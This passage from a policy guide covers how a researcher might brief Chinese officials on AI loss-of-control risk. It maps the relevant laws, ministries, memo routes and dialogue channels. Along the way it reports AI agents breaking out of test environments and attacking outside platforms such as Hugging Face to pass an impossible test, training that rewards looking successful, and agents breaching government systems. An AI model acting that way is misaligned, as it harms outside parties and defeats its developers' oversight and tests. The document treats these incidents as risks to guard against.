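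Two American laws cover agents of foreign governments. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who agrees to operate in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government must notify the attorney general first or risk up to ten years in prison. Diplomats and most ordinary business dealings are exempt. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people to register if they do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign principal. A researcher who briefs Chinese officials on her own initiative is normally not their agent. She could become one if she agreed to take their requests to Congress, so she should decline or get legal advice first.

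Two Chinese laws could affect a meeting held in mainland China. The counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023, can cover documents and data related to national security even if they aren't formally secret. A foreigner who asks about military AI or takes home internal papers could endanger herself and her hosts. The law on foreign nongovernmental organizations, in force since 2017, generally requires these groups to register an office or file a temporary activity with a Chinese partner, so it also matters to a researcher sent by a nonprofit. Both laws give the authorities wide discretion, so a Chinese lawyer should review the plan.

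### A one-page outline

Suppose an American researcher at a nonprofit has an hour with Chinese officials who have read TC260's safety framework. Her draft has 13 items.

| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who funds her, and what she thinks of chip controls | Include first | The officials can look it up, and should hear it from her |
| TC260's passage on models that broke out of test environments | Include | It starts from a concern the officials already know |
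| The Hugging Face break-in, in three sentences | Include | It is public, documented and requires no forecast |
| The technical steps of the break-in | Cut | They would help attackers and add nothing to the warning |
| The fact that released models can exploit software flaws | Include without scores | The warning isn't believable without it |
| OpenAI's stronger unreleased model | Cut | It could turn the hour into a discussion of secret weapons |
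| Why training can reward an AI for looking successful | Include | It explains why a good test result may not show that a system is safe |
| The company in Hangzhou or San Francisco | Include | It gives both governments the same decision |
| China's theft of model weights in *AI 2027* | Cut | It assigns blame, and the danger exists without it |
| A range of dates for AGI, with dissenters | Include in two sentences | One date would sound more certain than the evidence allows |
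| Checks for impossible tasks and for contact between agents | Include | A Chinese company benefits even if no American company does the same |
| An unpublished training method that reduces deception | Cut | It may raise capability, and the export rules may cover it |
| Terms for a US-China agreement | Cut | She can't speak for Washington, and the Logan Act might apply |

Several of the details she cuts are already public. She leaves them out because they would draw attention to who is winning, but she shouldn't deny them. If an official asks about the unreleased model, she can confirm what OpenAI has published and decline to guess at the rest. If he asks who is ahead, she can answer that most estimates put American companies months ahead, and that the estimates are uncertain.

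### Check that they understood it as meant

For the first check, before the meeting, one translator translates the outline into Chinese, and a second, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back into English. Any change in meaning will probably involve words with more than one sense, such as *anquan*. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks on AI since 2019, and each side has published three reports on terminology that a translator can consult.

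During the meeting, the researcher can ask an official how he would explain the main point to a colleague, and whether the danger would disappear if a Chinese company built the system first. If he says it would, he has heard a warning about America rather than about AI. She should then return to the example of a company that could be in either country, because more evidence of what AI can do would make his misunderstanding worse.

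The official's questions are informative too. Sheehan finds that a dialogue often makes clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. If the official asks how to detect contact between agents, he is probably thinking about control. If he asks only how many months behind China is, he may be thinking about the race, although anyone might be curious about that.

Afterward, the two sides can agree on a one-page summary in both languages, so that the note sent up through the ministry is based on an accurate text. Guest and Williams suggest that a debrief might help participants notice if they left with a skewed impression of the other side's capabilities. A second conversation a few weeks later is a better test of understanding than polite agreement on the day, because by then the official will have had to explain the idea to someone else.

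These checks measure whether an official understands the danger, but he can understand it and still want China to go faster. In that case the researcher should ask him why, since explaining the danger again is unlikely to change his mind.

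## Choose whom to brief and through which channel

An official who understands the danger and still wants China to go faster may be giving his ministry's view as much as his own. A trade negotiator, an intelligence officer and an economic planner would each take something different from the same briefing, and none of them could make commitments for the others. Someone who wants to "tell China" about the risk has to choose specific people and work out what they would do with the message.

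### Who has a say over AI

Xi and the rest of the Politburo Standing Committee set the direction. Party commissions coordinate the ministries, with separate commissions for cyberspace, science and technology, foreign affairs, national security and the armed forces. The internet regulator also serves as the cyberspace commission's staff, and the science ministry has done the same for the science and technology commission since 2023, so each has a route to a party body above its own rank. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission rather than the State Council, so a paper circulated among the civilian ministries doesn't automatically reach the generals.

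| Body | What it mostly wants | What it could do with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Top leaders and party commissions | Growth, self-reliance and control | Change the direction for everyone else |
| Foreign ministry | A say for China in global rules | Carry messages and propose talks |
| Commerce ministry and trade negotiators | Stable trade and fewer chip controls | Raise it in the current talks with Washington |
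| Planning ministry | AI at work across the economy | Change targets and spending |
| Industry ministry | Strong Chinese companies and chips | Have its institutes write tests and standards |
| Science ministry | Research programs and a larger role | Fund safety research |
| Internet regulator | AI that stays within the rules | Require tests from companies |
| Armed forces | Faster decisions than an opponent's | Keep people in command of weapons |
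| State security ministry | Protection from foreign spies and hackers | Investigate intrusions and tighten security at laboratories |
| Local governments | Investment, laboratories and jobs | Pay for safety institutes |
| Companies | Better models, customers and chips | Change how they test their own agents |
| Advisers at universities and institutes | Influence on policy, and for some a lower risk of catastrophe | Turn the warning into a proposal |

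This is a simplification, since people inside a ministry also disagree. The economic bodies are the largest group, and most of them want to see AI in use. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". David Edelman, a former White House official also on the podcast, agrees that Beijing is focused on applications, but thinks the idea of a race is more deeply rooted there than in the United States, where politicians often use it to justify what they already wanted to do. A planner of the sort Chan describes might find a talk about superintelligence irrelevant, while one who already believed in a race might use it to support his next budget request.

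Companies have less formal power, but successful ones can quickly gain access to top leaders. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, met both the premier and Xi soon after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. He had that access because his company was doing well, so he is unlikely to advocate a slower pace. But his engineers could start using a new safety check long before any ministry writes a rule about it.

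### How a memo reaches the top

Most advisers can't reach Xi directly, so they write to people who can. A professor who found the warning convincing might put it in a short internal report (内参, *neican*, "internal reference"), which universities, institutes and state media produce for officials rather than the public. Her university or institute decides whether to send it on. It may go to a ministry, or to the general offices of the State Council and the party's Central Committee, whose staff manage many of the documents that leaders see. A leader who finds the report useful can write a comment on it, called a 批示 (*pishi*), and ministries then have to respond.

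Any of these offices can stop the memo. Her institute may think the subject is too sensitive, a ministry may see a threat to its own program, and a general office may have too many other memos that day. Chinese universities often count leaders' comments on memos when they evaluate researchers, which gives authors a reason to choose subjects and conclusions that leaders will like.

A memo that gets through may also change on the way, even if nobody who handles it lies or misunderstands AI. Suppose the professor writes that AI agents attacked an outside company because their developers had set them an impossible test, and that Chinese developers should check for the same fault. Her institute adds a paragraph on national security to get the memo read. A ministry official cuts the technical explanation of the test but keeps the attack. The leader receives half a page reporting that American AI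 can attack foreign platforms by itself, and writes "strengthen our capabilities" in the margin.

Other routes include a Politburo study session like Gao Wen's or a seat on an expert committee. A foreign briefer can't see what gets passed along any of these routes and, given the counter-espionage law, shouldn't ask to see the memos. She can make distortion less likely by talking to advisers at two institutions that report to different ministries, so that no single editor decides what gets passed on.

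### The China AI Safety and Development Association

American and British officials who want to discuss AI safety with China look for a counterpart to their own government institutes. The nearest is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews to work out what kind of body it is.

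China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes has been traced to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. In 2023, senior Chinese figures attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and signed an international statement on extinction risk, which made the subject more respectable in China. Britain and the United States then set up their institutes, and the Chinese group created an organization that could talk to them. Its leading figures are Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

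CnAISDA is a network of existing organizations centered on Tsinghua University, which supplies its address and telephone number. Its other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Forming a network saved the government from choosing one institute over the others. The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, describes it better than the English one because it means a research network for AI development and safety, with development listed first.

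The association's leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. They suspect that the government backed the association largely to get China represented in international discussions. The support was still notable because Beijing usually prefers to discuss global rules at the United Nations.

As of June 2025, CnAISDA showed few signs of testing models itself or doing other substantial work inside China. Some of its members test models, including for whether they would help someone make dangerous chemicals, though outsiders can't always judge how well the members do this. A briefer can find good listeners at CnAISDA, but the association can't give companies orders or make promises on Beijing's behalf.

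One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), should make a briefer more careful. It sits under the industry ministry and has little record in AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and does some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues think it may be in the network to provide administrative support or to speak for development. In either case, anyone who addresses the whole network should assume that people who work on chips and weapons will also learn what was said.

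### What the experts' talks have done

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua is the longest-running of the Track 2 talks considered here. It held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, or about one every six months, which is reasonable for agreeing on definitions but slow for responding to a new model. Its formal subject is AI and international security. Xiao and colleagues, who write from the Tsinghua side, say that Track 2 talks in recent years have also covered loss of control, AI-enabled hacking and biological risks.

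Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua group, gives an example of how such talks can help. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people should always control nuclear weapons. Sun would like to extend the principle to other strategic weapons. Someone first has to define which weapons those are, and he suggests that experts start doing so in Track 2. Officials would find this awkward because any list they proposed would reveal something about their own forces.

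The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists and governance experts, with less emphasis on security policy. The first meeting was in Britain in October 2023, and later ones took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among the conveners. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This red line addresses a worry very close to the one behind *AI 2027*, and prominent Chinese scientists had endorsed it a year before that scenario came out.

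Neither series has obviously changed what either government does. Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua center, says the talks reduce misunderstanding. She is well placed to know, but she also has a reason to view them favorably. The participants also overlap. Yao is in both the scientists' dialogues and CnAISDA, and Tsinghua is at the center of both CnAISDA and the Brookings talks. An American could attend all three, hear similar worries each time, and conclude that the Chinese government shares them, after mostly meeting one group of people who know each other.

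### Geneva and after

Track 1 talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Chinese officials came from the foreign ministry, the planning ministry and other bodies. By the two governments' accounts, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to have the main role in setting rules. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

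Trump started again with different people. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol", mainly to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Sun told the same reporters that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might help.

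The governments did nearly the opposite. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on September 20 for trade talks that also covered AI. Four days later the commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trade officials who handle chip controls now also handle AI safety. That makes it easier for either side to trade one for the other, which Sheehan advised Washington against. One advantage of this channel is that He Lifeng far outranks the diplomats who went to Geneva.

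After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and talks it prefers to call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking and repeated that the United Nations should be central, Xinhua reported. Diplomats had helped lead the Chinese side in Geneva. But on October 8, when a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, the ministry's spokeswoman told him to ask the department in charge, Wall Street News reported.

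Bessent described the plans in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange is the item on the official agenda closest to what a safety-minded briefer would want to discuss.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the meeting included this. China's state news agency reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure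 that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), and that wording doesn't mention the military. A briefer can tell Chinese officials that both governments have endorsed human control of AI, but she shouldn't say that Xi has agreed to the military limit Bessent described.

By then, both sides had confirmed November 27 for the next round and were preparing for it through the trade consultations, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Public confirmation that the meeting took place is hard to find, as is a list of attendees. Anyone planning a briefing should look for that list first, because it would show which ministries now work on AI with the Americans. If only trade officials went, the regulators who oversee Chinese developers may still have heard nothing directly.

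Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks.

### The incident channel

The channel is separate from the dialogue, and so far it is mostly an intention. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

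VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation* gives three specialists' views on which incidents the channel might handle. Paul Triolo would expect an alert when an autonomous agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates research accidents from deliberate attacks, and says that anything involving nuclear command should go quickly to both leaders.

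If the victim of the Hugging Face break-in had been a Chinese ministry, Triolo's rule would have required a call, but Chan's might not have, since nothing shut down and nobody was harmed. Yet the ministry would have been trying to work out whether it was under attack, which is when a call would help most. A low threshold would also mean more reports, though, and a rival would learn something from each one about what a company's models can do. Triolo warns that the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information.

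The channel also depends on companies telling their own governments first. Triolo says both countries would need a system for that, along with some technical staff. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were the attackers, so until then there was nothing to report over a hotline. A private expert can't use the channel, but she can work on these gaps in Track 2, for example by asking Chinese and American engineers to classify the same ten incidents and comparing their answers.

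### Comparing the channels

The channels differ in who hears the message, how frankly people can talk, whether a government can later disown what someone said, and how fast the process moves. The ratings below are judgments, and a good personal relationship can make any of them wrong.

| Channel | Access | Candor | Deniability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua talks | Security scholars with official contacts | High after years of meetings | High | Slow |
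| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Leading scientists | High on technical risk | High, except for published statements | Slow |
| CnAISDA | Advisers and several institutes | Moderate in a large group | Moderate | Moderate |
| Party-run political dialogue | Officials, local governments, universities | Low | Low once state media report it | Depends on the calendar |
| Government dialogue | Vice premier and ministries | Low at first | Low | Slow to arrange, fast to act on |
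| Incident channel | Duty officers, then leaders | Limited to the incident | Very low | Potentially hours |

The party-run dialogue is easy to overlook because it is neither a ministry channel nor a private one. On November 12, Liu Haixing, who heads the Central Committee's International Department, addressed a meeting in Beijing with American party representatives, strategists and business people. Chinese agencies, local governments, think tanks and universities also sent people, according to Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026). Such a meeting is the wrong place to describe how AI might kill everyone, but a researcher could meet people there from several agencies that rarely come to AI safety workshops, and ask for a smaller conversation later.

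Deniable channels let people speak freely, but they also let a Chinese expert who privately supports pacing AI disown that support as soon as a minister objects. If a message requires Beijing to rely on an American promise, it has to go through a channel where Washington can't deny having made the promise.

### Taking one message through the system

Suppose the message is that AI agents can break out of a test and attack outsiders to pass it, that developers can check for this, and that the two governments should tell each other when it happens. The best order starts with the people who can find mistakes in the message and ends with the people who can act on it.

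The researcher first takes the public evidence to a few technical experts who test models, perhaps at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. She asks whether they have seen anything similar and could look for it in a Chinese model in a closed environment. If they find it, the warning no longer depends on an American company's word. If they don't find it, she should say so at every later meeting.

She and the Chinese testers then talk to a policy adviser at each of two institutions. The advisers know which current policy the idea fits, and could attach it, for instance, to the safety standard for AI agents that China has started to draft. They also know which sentences will sound like an American demand. If both think the moment is wrong, she should wait, because they will still have to work there after she leaves.

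The advisers, not the American, send the same page to the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the foreign ministry and the commerce ministry in the same week. The regulator could require the check, and the industry ministry's institutes could write it. The diplomats and trade officials could use it to propose a threshold for the incident channel. The state security ministry and the armed forces should also get the page, so that when they find a strange intruder they know an accident is possible. Sending it to all of them at once keeps any one ministry from claiming it as its own discovery or hiding it from the others.

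By this stage, a leader would receive a modest proposal that several ministries had already read, with Chinese test results attached. He could approve it without deciding whether superintelligence will arrive in 2028. If American officials raised the same proposal in the government dialogue that month, he would also know that Washington might act on it too.

At three months a step, this would take a year, which is a large part of the time left if Kokotajlo's dates are right. A briefer could save time by combining the first two steps, since many of the advisers are scientists. Going straight to a leader would save more time, but his staff would send the paper to the same ministries and experts for comment, who would be seeing it for the first time and might suspect an American trick.

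An actual accident reverses the order. If an American AI agent were loose in a Chinese power company's network, Washington should tell Beijing's leaders and technical staff at once and could inform the advisers later.

### If only one ministry hears it

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the People's Liberation Army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than an opponent. If the message goes only to an officer at a military research academy, he may see the Hugging Face attack as a possible weapon and a threat to his own networks. If he then classifies his report, the army could study how to make agents cooperate in attacks, while the internet regulator, which could have told companies how to prevent this, would never see the paper. Chinese developers would go on running tests with the same flaw.

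The armed forces still need to hear about loss of control, but they should hear about it alongside civilians who would use the information differently. Liao himself says that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war, and that there are too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war.

Briefing only the foreign ministry would do less harm, but also less good. Diplomats would probably turn the message into a position that calls for cooperation, refers to the United Nations and complains about chip controls. They might mean all of it sincerely, but the ministry still couldn't make a company change its tests, and in October it had to refer a reporter elsewhere for information about the AI talks. American officials would hear better statements from Beijing and might mistake them for a change in what Chinese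 laboratories do. Other Chinese ministries might meanwhile suspect the diplomats of offering American negotiators something they had no authority to give.

### Who should speak

A Chinese scientist is usually the best person to deliver the technical part of the message. She can describe the danger in terms her government already uses, and officials are unlikely to suspect her of working for the US government. Whether to speak has to be her choice, because she bears the personal risk. She may also disagree with the American briefer about what follows from the evidence, and officials would have good reason to distrust a briefer who only wanted her to deliver an American script.

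Speakers from other countries can help where being American is an obstacle. Britain's AI Security Institute has seen a Chinese model get around one of its test environments, so its staff can discuss failures by both American and Chinese systems. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. An Australian official could describe finding an American company's agent in her own government's system and explain what information she wishes she had been given. Chinese officials may still see Britain and Australia primarily as American allies. This is less of a problem for scientists from Singapore, though, like private Americans, they can't speak for the US government.

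Only American officials can say what the United States would do, and they don't agree among themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the safety talks with China. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers. Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions but then played them down. Bessent is also publicly committed to keeping America's technological lead, which he argues is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

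In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Chinese officials realize that divisions in the Trump administration are behind the latest restrictions, and that they need to negotiate with the friendlier parts of his team. But the same article reports that Treasury and the State Department helped draft the restrictions, so the split isn't clear-cut. Views also differ in Congress, where Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, while Trump has promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who count Washington's shifting politics among the threats to the truce between the US and China.

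An American who says "Washington thinks" is treating a government as a single actor, the same mistake people make when they talk of "telling China". She should name the official or agency she means and give the date. She should also expect questions about who is winning the argument in Washington, because a Chinese official may find that more useful than her message about AI. She can refer him to public statements and return to her subject. If she wants the American side to be ready when a Chinese ministry responds, she should tell more than one US agency about her message, because a single agency might misread the reply. Treasury could treat it as a move in the trade talks, and Commerce might see only a request for chips.
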